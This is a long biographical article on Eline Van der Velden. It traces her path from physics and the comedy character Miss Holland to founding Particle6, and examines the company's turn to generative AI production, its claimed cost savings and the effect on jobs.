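# Eline Van der Velden: from comedy performer to founder of the AI studio Particle6

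## Training in theatre and physics, and the character Miss Holland (to 2018)

Eline Van der Velden is a Dutch performer, writer and producer based in England, where she founded and runs the London production company Particle6. The company began with conventional video and now works mainly with generative AI. She became widely known in 2025, when Particle6 presented Tilly Norwood, a fictional young woman made with generative AI, as an AI actress. SAG-AFTRA, the main American union for screen actors and other performers, condemned the character. By then Van der Velden had worked in television and online video for about sixteen years. She spent a good part of her early career on Miss Holland, a fictional Dutch beauty queen she played herself.

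### Theatre school and physics

Van der Velden comes from the Dutch Caribbean island of Curaçao and moved to England at 14 to attend a performing arts school in Tring, Hertfordshire. Her biographies variously call the school the Arts Educational School, ArtsEd Tring and Tring Park School for the Performing Arts. She told the magazine Discover Benelux that she had first wanted to go to the stage school in New York that Britney Spears had attended, but her parents refused and introduced her to London's musical theatre instead.

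At Tring she studied musical theatre and was, by her own account, a terrible singer. Audiences will forgive a bad singer in a comic song but not in a serious ballad, so she relied on her acting and played her songs for laughs. She tells much the same story in *I TALK TO Eline Van Der Velden* (2018), an interview on the television blog I Talk Telly, and adds that being foreign probably helped.

Alongside the theatre course she took A-levels in physics and maths, the exams that English pupils sit at about 18. Both her teachers were women. She told Commissariat (2018), in *Once a physicist*, that she never thought of the subjects as unusual for a girl until she counted the women in her first-year lecture theatre at university.

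Van der Velden has given different reasons for studying physics. In the same Physics World interview, she said she wanted to contribute something to the world and, because energy supplies were finite, hoped to help with nuclear fusion. A few months earlier, she had told I Talk Telly that physics was "more of a comedy decision", the most ridiculous subject she could have picked, and that she had wanted to be an astronaut until she accepted that she was afraid of flying. Both accounts may be true, but each suits its publication's readers, and most of what is known about her early career comes from interviews like these.

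Van der Velden took an MSci in physics at Imperial College London, a four-year undergraduate degree that ends at master's level. In *Alumni gather at the House of Lords*, Imperial's writers Warren and Rowater list her as "MSci Physics 2008", and she also calls the degree an MSci. Some profiles list it as an MSc, which in Britain normally means a separate postgraduate course, and IMDb's *Eline Van der Velden* has "Master's in Science". British Comedy Guide's *Miss Holland comes to BBC Three* (2018) describes a physics degree "with a masters in nuclear fusion", which suggests a second degree, but fusion was the field of her project within the MSci.

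Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones, which releases energy. Because nuclei repel each other, they only join if they collide very fast, so the fuel has to be extremely hot. At those temperatures, atoms separate into electrons and positively charged ions, which form a plasma. A plasma that touches a solid wall cools down and damages the wall. Charged particles tend to spiral along magnetic field lines, so a magnetic field can hold the plasma away from the walls. Particles would leak out of the ends of a straight field, so physicists bend it into a ring, or torus, and a plasma in that shape is a toroidal plasma. The best-known machine of this type is the tokamak, which NWO-I, a Dutch organisation of research institutes, describes as a device that uses strong magnetic fields to contain very hot plasma and so achieve fusion.

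Van der Velden told Commissariat that her project was on "the statistical properties of ion flows in a toroidal plasma". The flow of ions in a ring-shaped plasma is turbulent, so nobody can usefully predict where each particle will go. Physicists can instead describe the flow statistically by measuring its average speed, how much it varies from that average, and how often large bursts occur. This matters for fusion because ions that drift outwards take heat with them, and a plasma that loses heat too fast stops fusing.

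She spent her third year at the École polytechnique fédérale de Lausanne (EPFL), a Swiss technical university. It is uncertain whether she worked on a tokamak there. IBC's *Eline van der Velden*, the speaker biography for a broadcasting trade fair held in Amsterdam in September 2026, says she spent a year "working on a nuclear fusion Tokamak reactor in Lausanne". This is plausible, because EPFL has a tokamak, called TCV, on which FuseNet, a European network for fusion education, supported a student studying energetic ions in 2025. But her older biographies don't mention the machine, and her own account from 2018 mentions only Lausanne and a toroidal (ring-shaped) plasma, which is not unique to tokamaks. TCV is also an experiment, so "reactor" overstates what it is.

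She considered an academic career but decided against a PhD because she also wanted to write and perform. She told Science Focus, the BBC's popular-science magazine, that she had kept an analytical approach to life from physics. When de Jong (2026) asked her in *Tilly Norwood* where her interest in AI began, she emphasised coding instead, saying she had been heavily involved with coding and computing as a student, including in her fusion work. This is probably true, since the statistics of a turbulent flow are hard to work out without a computer. However, coding did not come up when Commissariat and Science Focus asked about her physics. At the time, the degree mostly gave her a way to pay the rent, and it would be a mistake to read it as early preparation for an AI company.

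### Dutch television and Los Angeles

After graduating she acted, and tutored children in maths and physics to support herself. Wonder Women Tech's *Eline Van Der Velden*, another speaker biography, says she had parts on Dutch television from 2009. The series included *De Troon* ("The Throne"), a period drama; *Beatrix*, about the Dutch queen; and *Overspel* ("Adultery"), where she played Jennifer. *Overspel* won a Golden Calf, the main Dutch film and television prize. In Belgium she had a part opposite Jamie Dornan in the film *Flying Home*. IBC describes her as the star of the Dutch series, while Wonder Women Tech describes her as "gaining parts" in them. The second description is closer to her own in 2018, when she spoke of acting in a few TV series.

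She also auditioned in Hollywood, for what she calls "damsel in distress" roles. She says she arrived at 23, which would be around 2009, so her American and Dutch work probably overlapped. Her agent kept asking her to blow-dry her hair properly, buy make-up and wear a tight dress that showed her cleavage. She told Discover Benelux that at every audition someone told her to lose weight, when she was probably the thinnest she had ever been. She kept tutoring in Hollywood to cover her living costs.

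In Los Angeles, Van der Velden trained at the Upright Citizens Brigade, a theatre and school for improvised comedy. She credits it with developing both her writing and her performing. She also began to write, direct and produce in Los Angeles.

Van der Velden went to Los Angeles to be an actress, and it did not work out. She responded to the auditions by writing a part for herself, which brought her an award and eventually a BBC series, with her own face on screen throughout. Sarah (2026), in *Taffy Brodesser-Akner's interview with AI "actress" Tilly Norwood is absolutely haunting*, a column on the celebrity site LaineyGossip, argues that Van der Velden is finally getting the breaks she longed for as an actress, only through a computer, and has buried her own career behind the character's face. Her experience in Los Angeles gives this explanation some support, but it skips about a decade,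 including the award and the series.

### Miss Holland online

Van der Velden calls the British comedian Sacha Baron Cohen her idol. He became famous with invented characters, such as Ali G and Borat, who interview people who take them for real. She created Miss Holland, a crude Dutch beauty queen, because nobody had done a female version, she told Discover Benelux.

The first clips were shot... on a budget of almost nothing, on the seafront boulevard in Venice, a beach district of Los Angeles.

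She produced, directed and edited the series herself, with one cameraman and unpaid help from friends. IMDb dates the series from 2011, while Wonder Women Tech and Discover Benelux date it from 2012. The later date fits better with her remark to Commissariat that it took five years to get a broadcaster to commission a programme with the character.

She put the clips on YouTube and on Dailymotion, a French video-sharing site, where they drew millions of views. In 2013 Miss Holland won Best Online Comedy at the Lovie Awards, which honour European internet work, with Stephen Fry as judge. A second video, a parody of the dating site Match.com that she made with Daniel Healy, reportedly won the public vote in the same category, which would explain why her biographies call her a double winner. WeAreTheCity's *Inspirational Woman*, a profile from October 2019, credits the 2013 prize to the BBC version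 of Miss Holland, but that series came out five years later.

The Match.com parody came out under the name Bad News Crew, a sketch show that made her the top-ranked "Maker", or original creator, on Dailymotion. The sketches did not cover their costs. Van der Velden told WeAreTheCity that she was spending all her tutoring money on them until she realised she couldn't keep it up, left Los Angeles and started again as a marketing intern in London. She had no contacts in British television, and her old classmates could not help much because few people from Imperial end up working in the media.

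The character survived the move. In June 2016, well before the BBC series, Miss Holland was already in the British press for asking England fans to teach her the national anthem. (The series' later publicity, which promised her arrival in the UK "for the very first time", overlooks this.)

### How the comedy works

Baron Cohen plays characters who seem to know nothing, so they can ask questions that no real interviewer could get away with. The comedy comes from watching a polite stranger decide how to respond. Van der Velden adopted this method almost unchanged. Chortle's *BBC Three goes Dutch* (2018) reported that, in publicity for the BBC series, she compared Miss Holland to a child who asks the obvious questions. That year, those questions were about Brexit and what it meant to be British. As a foreigner who adores the royal family and wants to become a British lady, Miss Holland has a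 reason to ask them.

The beauty queen's costume also makes it easier to stop strangers in the street. Van der Velden speaks of a "Disney princess effect", in which people feel they can talk to a woman in a sash and a crown.

Miss Holland dresses as a beauty queen but has hairy armpits and no manners. Van der Velden points out that the character's claim to be the world's most popular beauty queen means nothing. She traces Miss Holland to her own sense of being incompetent at "being girly", and the character also seems to draw on her auditions in Los Angeles. The joke is on both Miss Holland, who tries hard and fails, and the standard she is trying to meet.

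In the first BBC episode, a beautician and Chloe Crowhurst, a contestant from the dating show *Love Island*, turn Miss Holland into a proper British beauty queen, with waxing, fake tan, eyelashes, nails and hair. Van der Velden had stopped shaving for the part a month before the planned shoot, but filming was repeatedly delayed until October, so she ended up growing her body hair for nine months. When Crowhurst saw Miss Holland's armpits, her mouth dropped open and she told her to put her arms down. Van der Velden told Science Focus that the episode left her amazed at what people expect of women, and that she could never keep up with it herself.

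She prepared heavily despite the apparent chaos. She spent a year writing the BBC series, and told I Talk Telly that for each exchange she mapped out three things the other person might say and three ways she could react. If that means one reaction per answer, three questions in a row would have twenty-seven branches, so she couldn't have scripted a whole conversation this way, but the preparation could usually give her a good next line. She improvised the rest, which by her own estimate was a lot.

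Van der Velden told Stone (2019), in *Eline van der Velden talks Crazy Science*, that she used to love being on stage but switched to online video because it reached so many more people. Improvising, or "messing with the public", was her way of getting back the thrill of a live audience.

### What the public knew

All of this depends on people believing that Miss Holland is real, at least during filming. Van der Velden judges her acting by whether they do.

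In the early clips, Van der Velden and her crew did not tell people that Miss Holland was a character. "We used to not tell them!" she said to I Talk Telly in 2018, adding that this was no longer allowed, though she did not say whose rule had changed. For the BBC series, the crew told people that they were taking part in a reality show about a crazy Dutch beauty queen. Afterwards Van der Velden told them the truth, and they had to consent. She said they typically needed at least ten minutes to take it in, and would ask whether she was really not a beauty queen, whether she was Dutch ("Not really"), and whether she had meant anything she said.

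The BBC version still deceived people during filming, which is why the publicity could refer to "unsuspecting contributors" and Van der Velden could tell Discover Benelux that none of them had any clue. But she now needed their consent afterwards, and this affected the comedy. As she saw it, Baron Cohen could make people angry and let the encounter turn hostile. She needed people to enjoy meeting Miss Holland, because anyone who hated the experience would refuse consent and she would lose the scene. This probably pushed the series towards jokes at the character's expense and away from interviews that humiliated their subjects, although her temperament also inclined her that way. She told Science Focus that she gets very scared about breaking laws and would never go as far as Baron Cohen.

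In 2026 she told de Jong that Tilly Norwood did not feel fundamentally different from what she had been making for twenty years, "always to provoke reactions". The figure of twenty years is approximate, since it reaches back to her time as a physics student. The description fits Miss Holland, but that character worked only on people who did not know she was invented, whereas Particle6 announced from the start that Tilly Norwood was artificial, and the people who reacted knew this.

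### The BBC Three series

BBC Three, then an online-only channel, released the six episodes, each about five minutes long, between 16 March and 20 April 2018. After the makeover, a former royal butler teaches Miss Holland how to be classy. According to British Comedy Guide's episode list, she then takes on the British citizenship test, Christianity and Islam, and rugby. In the last episode, according to the same site's *Miss Holland*, she goes on a date with a ginger man she hopes will become her "Great British love". The model for the man is Prince Harry, who was about to marry Meghan Markle.

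The series was a small production, though much bigger than the Venice clips. The *Miss Holland* entry on FilmFreeway, a site filmmakers use to submit work to festivals, lists the budget as £45,000, or £7,500 an episode. Van der Velden directed it with the French actress Leslie Coutterand and wrote it with six others, including Daniel Healy from the Match.com parody. She was pleased that she could pay people who had once worked for nothing. She also praised the BBC's commissioners, who she thought knew how to turn a successful online show into better television, although a channel's rules left her less freedom than she had had on her own. The Dutch public channel NPO 3 also released the series online.

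By then she was a regular on BBC Three, where she had also fronted a series of street experiments. In the same year she appeared in *Soft Border Patrol*, a BBC comedy about policing the Irish border after Brexit.

Independent criticism of *Miss Holland* is hard to find. British Comedy Guide's *Press clippings* lists two interviews with Van der Velden and the site's own announcement of the series, but no reviews. The "millions of views" cited in nearly every article date from before the launch, so they refer to the earlier clips and don't measure the audience for the BBC episodes. The best outside evidence that the character was funny is therefore the 2013 Lovie Award and the fact that two public broadcasters took the series.

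Van der Velden hoped to send Miss Holland to Japan, France and Germany next. In May 2019 she told Stone that she had just filmed Miss Holland at the European Parliament and was writing a new series for the character, but British Comedy Guide lists only one Miss Holland series.

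## Online video, Makers Channel and the first years of Particle6 (about 2013 to 2022)

Back in London, Van der Velden worked as a marketing intern and then had what she described to WeAreTheCity as "a few jobs as a producer". Her biographies name only one employer from those years, Endemol Beyond, the online-video arm of Endemol, the television group behind *Big Brother*. By June 2016 she was running the British branch of a video platform.

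According to her IBC speaker biography, she launched YouTube shows at Endemol Beyond for KSI, a British YouTuber who became famous for videos of himself playing football games, and for other influencers. The biography gives no titles or dates, and speakers usually supply their own biographies. Digital TV Europe's *Makers OTT platform launches in the UK* (2016) also credits her with several digital shows for Endemol Beyond, so she very probably worked for the company, but the biography is the only source for the part about KSI.

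Her own sketches had drawn millions of views but lost money. At Endemol Beyond, someone else paid for the videos, and a star like KSI brought his own audience. She also kept performing. She told Stone that in 2014 she had worked with the comedians London Hughes, Emily Hartridge and Mae Martin, and she made an online series, *Sketch My Life*, with Hughes and Hartridge.

### Makers Channel and its sale

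Makers Channel, a free video platform funded by advertisers and brands, opened in the Netherlands in June 2015. It described itself as the "perfect mix of YouTube and Netflix", according to TVBEurope's *Makers Channel launches in UK*. Staff picked short videos and web series from around the internet, rather than letting creators upload their own as YouTube does, and added original series with social media stars. The six categories ranged from comedy and pranks to gaming. Creators of original content got 70% of the revenue, which the company claimed was among the highest shares in the business.

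Brands could also pay for videos made with influencers to reach their fans, and could track views almost live. The Dutch clients included L'Oréal and Danone.

The British service launched on 9 June 2016, with Hartridge among its performers. Van der Velden cited Miss Holland as her qualification for choosing the videos, saying, "as a web series fan myself, I know when something bombs." The press reported Miss Holland's national-anthem stunt the same month, and the two events may be connected.

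Advanced Television's *Makers Channel launches in UK* (2016) describes Van der Velden as running Makers Channel UK. IBC and Wonder Women Tech call her managing director of the Dutch platform, which overstates her role. Marko van Kampen was its chief executive in 2016, and the accountancy firm PwC names him as the founder in a later interview.

Five months after the British launch, on 8 November 2016, the Dutch arm of the Belgian newspaper publisher De Persgroep bought Makers Channel. inct's *Persgroep neemt online videoplatform Makers Channel over* (2016) reports that the platform had about 3.5 million video starts a month and had grown by more than 25% a month since it began. If that growth compounded over 16 months, the platform began with roughly 100,000 starts a month or fewer. De Persgroep wanted short videos for its Dutch readers and advertisers, and Makers Channel came with its own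 production team. The platform later became MyChannels, which made a live morning show for the newspaper *AD*. inct's report does not mention the British service.

Van der Velden doesn't either, and inct gives no price. IBC calls the sale an "exit" that allowed her to launch Particle6. An exit usually means that a start-up's owners have sold their shares, so the word suggests that she had some, as managing directors of young companies often do. But she told WeAreTheCity only that she had been a managing director "with a company sale" and could then start her own business, which would also be true if she had received a bonus or lost her job. It is unknown whether she had a stake or, if she did, what it was worth.

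### When Particle6 began

Accounts give at least four dates for Van der Velden's founding of Particle6. The company's website gives 2015, while other accounts give 2016. IBC places the founding after the sale, which means November 2016 at the earliest. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, Particle6 claims to have been a traditional production company for "over 15 years", which would mean it started in about 2010.

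The company register accounts for the last of these. Endole's *Particle Productions Ltd*, which provides company-register data, gives the company's incorporation date as 16 December 2010 and lists Van der Velden as its only director. Endole's *Particle6* identifies this company as the operator of the Particle6 brand, and the company's name also appears at the bottom of the Particle6 website.

The company has existed since 2010, but it may not have been a production business from the start. British actors and freelancers often set up a small company to handle their own income. In December 2010 Van der Velden was acting and had not yet started on Miss Holland, and she later spent several years working for other people.

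The best evidence for a later start is Hatch's *Founder, Particle6*, a case study of a training programme for female founders that she joined in 2018. Particle6 was then "in its second year", which puts its start in 2016 or 2017, close to IBC's version. Media for Growth's *From YouTube Sketches to Billion-View Campaigns with Eline van der Velden*, the notes to a podcast interview, instead describes Particle6 as "born from a BBC commission". The notes don't identify the commission, but BBC Three was running her series *Putting It Out There* by February 2017, three months after the Makers Channel sale. Both accounts could easily be true if the sale freed her to start a business and the BBC became its first big customer.

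She most likely registered a company in 2010 for her own work and turned it into a production business, under the name Particle6, in late 2016 or early 2017. The evidence for 2015 is the weakest, although she may have used the name for side work that year.

The founding date matters mostly for deciding which achievements belong to the company. Particle6 gives the year as 2015 on a web page that also lists among its achievements a Lovie Award for Best Online Comedy, which Van der Velden won in 2013.

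### Putting It Out There and the Gender Bias riddle

In *Putting It Out There*, a series of street experiments for BBC Three, Van der Velden dressed up as somebody harmless or official, did something odd in public and filmed the reactions. The subjects included body hair, high heels, spit and personal space. The BBC's *Meet the Dutch comic poking gentle fun at the Brits* describes the series as a funny "science experiment" which found, among other things, that people show little surprise when a stranger asks them for a deep kiss.

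Van der Velden told Stone in May 2019 that people were still watching videos she had made six years earlier, such as "the weird kiss video", and that BBC Three was reusing them. This would date her first experiments to around 2013, well before the BBC was involved.

In her favourite episode, she put on a hi-vis jacket and gave people orders, which they followed. She linked it to the 1960s experiments of the American psychologist Stanley Milgram, in which volunteers gave a stranger what they believed were electric shocks because an experimenter told them to. The comparison is loose, because Milgram was studying obedience to authority and uniforms were not his main subject. To show that the jacket made the difference, she would also have had to give the same orders in ordinary clothes, and she didn't mention doing so in her account to Stone. The episode still makes the point well on film, because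 viewers can see at once how little the jacket proves about the person wearing it.

According to a profile of Particle6 from Pact, the trade body for British independent producers, *Putting It Out There* has had 10 million views and the Gender Bias riddle, a single BBC Three video, has had 14 million. In the best-known riddle of this kind, a boy's father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon refuses to operate on the boy because he is the surgeon's son. The riddle confuses listeners who assume that surgeons are men.

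Van der Velden told BBC Science Focus that the riddle was her most popular video. Its 14 million views are about four times what the whole of Makers Channel was drawing each month when De Persgroep bought it. She spoke to Stone of 14 million people, but one person can account for several views. WeAreTheCity gives "over 14m" as the total for all her online BBC work, but more sources, including her own interview, give that figure for the riddle alone, so WeAreTheCity probably confused the two.

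### Crazy Science

By 2018 Van der Velden wanted to get back to science. She told Commissariat that she missed the academic side after a decade of acting and comedy, and that ideally she would write and make programmes with science in them. The clearest result was *Crazy Science*, a series of short videos that BBC Three released in 2019. Each episode explained the research behind a surprising claim, such as that crying is a painkiller or that video games can be good for you. Her approach was to take real research and "surround it with a story and a bit of fun".

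For the episode on swearing, Van der Velden, a keen tennis player, used her own serve to test the claim that swearing can improve physical performance. She found that the ball went 10 km/h faster when she said the F-word as she hit it. She couldn't believe it, so she kept trying, and it kept working.

The comedy and the demonstration are the same thing here, a woman swearing on a tennis court, so viewers don't have to sit through one to get to the other. Her result is weak evidence. She was the only player, she knew which result would make the better episode, and she knew when she was swearing. A proper test would use many players, randomize which serves they swore on, and have them shout a harmless word on the rest, since shouting might help as much as swearing. But the serve only had to illustrate the research, and people will probably remember it longer than they would a graph.

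She was less careful about offending people than she had been with Miss Holland. In the episode on dying of a broken heart, she used a different man to demonstrate each of three stages of love (lust, attraction and attachment). She says this caused outrage on social media.

Particle6 may have produced *Crazy Science*. WeAreTheCity credits the company with short science videos, which may well include the series. However, *Crazy Science* is missing from Pact's list of the company's hits and from the credits in The Talent Manager's *Particle6 Productions*, an entry on a television recruitment site. The credits for *Miss Holland* and *Putting It Out There* are better supported because both titles appear on both lists.

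Van der Velden also kept acting in productions that her company didn't make. British Comedy Guide lists her only as a cast member, playing "Friend", in the 2016 comedy *No Filter*. She appeared in advertisements for the Dutch shampoo brand Andrélon that same year, and in the BBC's *Soft Border Patrol* in 2018.

### Schools, children, games and brands

Particle6 also made programmes that did not depend on its founder as a performer. It produced *World War Two: Eyewitnesses* for the BBC, and Pact names the programme among the company's hits. Its educational videos also appeared on BBC Bitesize and BBC Teach, which serve pupils and teachers, and on BBC Own It, a service about children's lives online. It made *Look See Wow!* for Sky Kids, though The Talent Manager lists the series under Sky1. The sources give no reliable date or audience figure for either programme, but *Look See Wow!* was out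 by August 2023, when the trade magazine Televisual named it and *Miss Holland* as Particle6's best-known work.

Televisual also called Particle6 the "UK production house" for *Genshin Impact*, a role-playing game from the Chinese company miHoYo. The phrase refers to videos supporting the game, including music video, not to work on the game itself. The game came out in 2020, so the videos probably date from then or later.

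Particle6 claims more than a billion views, and Media for Growth adds that it has produced over 50 programmes. The Gender Bias riddle and *Putting It Out There* together have 24 million views, and Van der Velden's *Walk of Shame* video has 2.8 million, which adds up to about 2.7% of a billion. If the total is right, nearly all the views must come from other work. Videos for a hugely popular game are the obvious candidate, but Particle6 gives no breakdown, so it's impossible to check.

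The rest of the work was for businesses, including the delivery company Deliveroo, the restaurant chain Pizza Express, the investment firm Kindred Capital and Cheeky Panda, which sells bamboo toilet paper. Van der Velden told WeAreTheCity that Particle6 made "boring" or "complicated" businesses look fun. She named both the Deliveroo campaign and *Miss Holland* when asked about her biggest achievement.

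### Many projects, few commissions

Brand work made sense for a company this small because television was unreliable. Van der Velden told Commissariat in 2018 that she always had at least ten projects on the go and that very few came off each year. A producer typically has to spend money developing an idea before a broadcaster agrees to pay for it, and most ideas never earn that money back. An advertiser usually arrives with a budget and a deadline. Particle6 has advertised branded videos for as little as £2,000 for a one-day shoot, compared with £7,500 for an episode of *Miss Holland*.

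The company grew quickly at first, but Van der Velden recalls in Hatch's case study that it had "no structure, and that wasn't very scalable". It made its first international sale in 2018, probably of *Miss Holland* to Dutch television. Investors were interested, but she was "very anti raising money" and did not know what the company was worth. She worked out a valuation during the course, and afterwards gave a new board of advisers options to raise finance. She also hired full-time employees alongside the freelancers and sent her four managers for training. She credited the course with the company's best quarter of the year. However, Hatch had an interest in publishing that claim, and the company might have had a good quarter anyway because it was already growing.

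Particle6 later went fully remote. British Comedy Guide's *Particle 6 Productions* lists two producers besides Van der Velden and describes the company as guided by "scientific principles". The Talent Manager's entry defines this "scientific approach" as "consistent user testing to shape the final creative". In user testing, a producer shows a draft to people similar to the intended audience, sees where they lose interest or miss the point, and changes the video before release.

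This is a sensible way to make an advertisement, and advertising agencies have done it for decades. Particle6 has not published the details needed to judge whether its method deserves to be called scientific, such as how many people watched each draft and whether the tested versions did better than untested ones. The label was useful in any case. Van der Velden told Commissariat that people continually underestimated her and that her physics degree was "like a golden ticket", because they took her seriously once they knew about it. A small company pitching to banks and broadcasters could benefit from the same credibility.

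Particle6 was also quick to try new formats. Before generative AI became its main business, the company advertised work in virtual reality and NFTs (digital certificates of ownership that people trade online) in its Pact profile.

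## How Particle6 turned to generative AI (2023 to 2026)

Generative AI is software trained on existing examples to produce new text, images, sound or video from instructions. Van der Velden gives three reasons for building her company around it. She had done a lot of computing as a physics student. She told de Jong that OpenAI's release of its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 was a turning point. Television budgets were also shrinking, so producers needed cheaper ways to work.

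She is less consistent about when she made the decision. In *Tilly is my Mickey Mouse* (2026), she told Priestley that she had become interested in AI about three years earlier. But she told the media-technology magazine FEED (2026) that she had decided "four years ago" to convert the company into an AI production studio. That interview appeared in the magazine's issue for the September 2026 IBC trade fair, which would put the decision slightly before ChatGPT's release.

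The company's announcement at the time was more modest. Advanced Television's *Particle6 Productions makes 3 new hires* (2023), published on 31 August, quotes Van der Velden as saying that AI had so far played "a small part" in the company's development. Filip Parulski, the head of post-production, used it most, and she was now encouraging everyone else to try it for basic tasks. She called the technology a little "dumb" and said it needed clever people to direct it. The announcement does not mention generating pictures, and it describes a strategy of making videos for every kind of screen. Only one of the three new employees, Moses Rathbone from the digital agency Digitas, had a job that involved AI. The others were a production manager from BBC Studios and a producer-director from Ukrainian television.

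Van der Velden probably started using chatbots in 2023, found them useful and went further as the tools improved, rather than deciding in 2022 to turn Particle6 into an AI studio. But she was already promoting AI in 2023. According to Televisual, she was due to speak about it that October at MIPCOM, a television market in Cannes, and in November at an industry summit.

Of her three reasons, budgets have the best support, because she complained about them in the 2023 announcement. ChatGPT fits the timing. The link to fusion is the weakest, because the announcement mentions her physics degree but not coding, and her earlier interviews about physics don't mention coding either. In The Drop's *You Won’t Need a Crew to Make a Hit Show* (April 2025), she compared waiting for a television commission to waiting for a bus that might never come. Commissioners were asking her whether she could make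 a show for a given fee, and AI let her say yes.

### From development to post-production

In the same interview, Van der Velden said her company's tools included the video generators Runway and Sora, the voice generator 11Labs (usually spelled ElevenLabs), and the chatbots ChatGPT and DeepSeek. In its FAQ, Particle6 divides the work into four stages.

In development, the team uses AI to brainstorm, try out stories and sketch how a programme might look. By April 2025 it also had a "format creator", which checks a new programme idea against existing shows to avoid duplicating them. It was using this with Hearst Networks, the group behind the History channels. In pre-production, AI helps with scripts, storyboards and the design of characters, voices, props and settings.

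Production changes the most. To generate a shot, someone types a description into a video model and often adds a reference image. The model starts with random noise and removes it step by step, using patterns learned from huge numbers of existing images, until the picture fits the description. The same description can give a different result each time, so much of the work is generating many versions and choosing between them. Van der Velden told The Drop that her team plans its shots but has to adapt, because "AI throws up weird things."

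In post-production, editors cut the shots together, adjust the colour, add sound and effects, and upscale the pictures, which means raising their resolution.

In a fully AI-generated video, a model produces every shot, although people still choose and edit the shots. A hybrid production combines generated material with real footage or performances. Particle6 also works on programmes that use AI only behind the scenes, where viewers see no generated material.

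The company's most ambitious hybrid project is *Storm Dogs*, a family film about five dogs who carry a lost two-year-old home through a flooded English countryside. GeekTyrant's *STORM DOGS Film Project Teams THE LION KING Director Rob Minkoff* reports that a crew will film the human roles conventionally. The toddler and the dogs will be photorealistic animated characters, made partly with AI. Actors will supply their expressions and timing through performance capture, which records a real performance to drive a digital character. This is a sensible use of the technology, since filming a toddler in a flood would be unsafe. The film is still at an early stage, and production should start in 2027. In September 2026, Taylor (2026), in *Tilly Norwood Creators Team With ‘Lion King’ Director Rob Minkoff*, described the director as a partner, while GeekTyrant reported only that he was "in advanced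 discussions".

### Programmes and advertisements

Hearst Networks has ordered at least three short series from Particle6. The first, *True Crime Secrets*, came out in January 2025. The other two show how quickly the use of AI moved from office work to on-screen content.

Sky History launched *Two Sides of History*, a series of five eight-minute episodes, on 1 September 2025. In each episode, two people with opposing views on a subject discuss it. The plan for the COVID-19 episode was to pair a frontline doctor with an anti-vaxxer, according to The Drop's *Particle6 secures new digital greenlight from Hearst Networks EMEA* (2025). Everyone on screen is real, and the crew filmed much of the series in a small studio. In Broadcast's *Particle6 founder Eline van der Velden on embracing tech*, Van der Velden and Parulski explain where the production used AI.

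Casting was the hard part because some episodes had dozens of candidates and the budget did not allow for filming every possible pair. The team interviewed candidates, turned the transcripts into detailed profiles and asked ChatGPT to write mock debates between them. Staff read these to see where two people might clash and how heated the debate could get. After filming, an Adobe tool removed the sound of creaky chairs. Another model analysed rough cuts, compared them with successful videos on the same platform and suggested where music should start and stop.

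Van der Velden called the mock debates a way to "prototype human chemistry". A producer could use them to anticipate arguments, since they drew on the candidates' own views. It is less clear whether a producer could also use them to predict how two strangers would get on, and she doesn't compare the mock debates with the real ones. She also doesn't say whether the candidates knew that ChatGPT was writing arguments in their names.

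*Straten van Toen* ("Streets of the Past"), a ten-part series for the HISTORY Channel in the Netherlands, used AI-generated scenes on screen. In each episode, the crew films presenter Corjan Mol visiting a Dutch street or square. AI then generates a scene of the same place in the past, in which Mol appears in a small role. At the end, the real Mol reflects on what happened. One episode covers the Rokin in Amsterdam, the site of the world's first stock exchange, and another covers a square in Utrecht where the Dutch Resistance was active. Van der Velden told Televisual that this was her company's first series to make major use of AI on screen, and TVBEurope's *The History Channel Netherlands commissions AI-led time travel series* reports that it was a first for Hearst too.

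The team based the scenes on paintings, engravings and photographs "to ensure accuracy", according to the announcement. But an engraving shows a street from only one angle, and a video model fills in the rest with invented detail, so expert checking matters more here than the source pictures. Utrecht University's *Straten van Toen* records that one of the university's medieval historians advised Particle6 on the accuracy of the medieval episodes.

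Most of the coverage repeats the announcement. Only Fontana (2025), in *AI-assisted history*, criticised the series, calling it perfectly staged but soulless. Fontana wrote this on 19 November 2025, before the planned January release, so the criticism applies more to the idea and the early images than to the finished episodes.

The advertising work is harder to assess. The Drop mentions a "viral" doughnut advertisement that Particle6 made with AI, but gives no client or viewing figures. The company labels another advertisement on its home page a spec ad, meaning that no brand ordered or endorsed it. The doughnut advertisement may have been one too. Particle6 does have paying customers. *Particle6 appoints Da Costa Gomez as Executive Creative Director* (Bhavnani, 2026) lists recent commercial work for the price-comparison site USwitch, Deliveroo, *Genshin Impact* and, in the US, the brand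 Ka-Ex. Two of those were clients before the company turned to AI. Particle6 also charges other production companies for help adopting the same tools.

### How much money AI saves

Van der Velden and her company have claimed at least five different savings. The last column applies each one to a production that would normally cost £100,000.

| Claimed saving | What it refers to | Where it appears | New cost |
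|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | "Production workflows" in general | The Drop, April 2025 | £40,000 |
| 90% | A rhetorical question about "10x output for 10% of the cost" | The Drop, April 2025 | £10,000 |
| Up to 80% | Production costs, in an advertisement for the company's services | Particle6, undated | £20,000 at best |
| About half | A fully AI-generated comedy sketch, and AI production generally | de Jong and Priestley, 2026 | £50,000 |
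| 30% | Productions that use AI for some parts, such as effects and establishing shots | de Jong, May 2026 | £70,000 |

Some of these figures are compatible, because a hybrid production still pays for actors and a crew and so should save less than a fully generated one. The 90% figure is the least credible. Taken literally, ten times the output for a tenth of the cost would make each programme 99% cheaper.

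The estimate of about half is the best supported. The sketch had sixteen characters and took a month, and Van der Velden reckoned that a conventional shoot would have taken two or three. But nobody made the conventional version, so she is comparing a real production with her own guess. Particle6 gives no breakdown for its 80% claim, though the same page advertises "published reports on AI cost-savings". Company accounts would not settle the matter, because they don't show what the same programme would have cost without AI. The most likely range is 30% to 50%, mainly because she gives those figures when describing a particular kind of production.

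She also makes large environmental claims. She told de Jong that a fully AI-generated film has less than 10% of the carbon footprint of a conventional one, and told Priestley that the reduction can reach 99%. Cutting out flights and sets would avoid a lot of emissions. However, she supports the second figure by equating one European flight with about a million AI prompts. That comparison is hard to evaluate without knowing which kind of prompt she means, because generating a video clip takes far more computing than answering a written question.

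### Jobs and the British Film Institute grant

Cheaper production worries the people whose wages make up much of the cost. Van der Velden argues that the real cause of job losses is a lack of money, which stops many projects from being made. She says that if AI makes those projects affordable, broadcasters can order more programmes and more people will work.

This depends on how many more programmes get made. If wages take the same share of every budget, the industry has to make twice as many productions to pay out the same amount in wages when each costs half as much, and five times as many when each costs 80% less. According to the headline of Screen Daily's *Tilly Norwood creator on "fascinating" backlash*, she predicts a three-fold increase in production. That would raise total spending by 50% at half the cost but cut it by 40% at a fifth of the cost, so her answer on jobs gets weaker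 as the saving Particle6 advertises increases.

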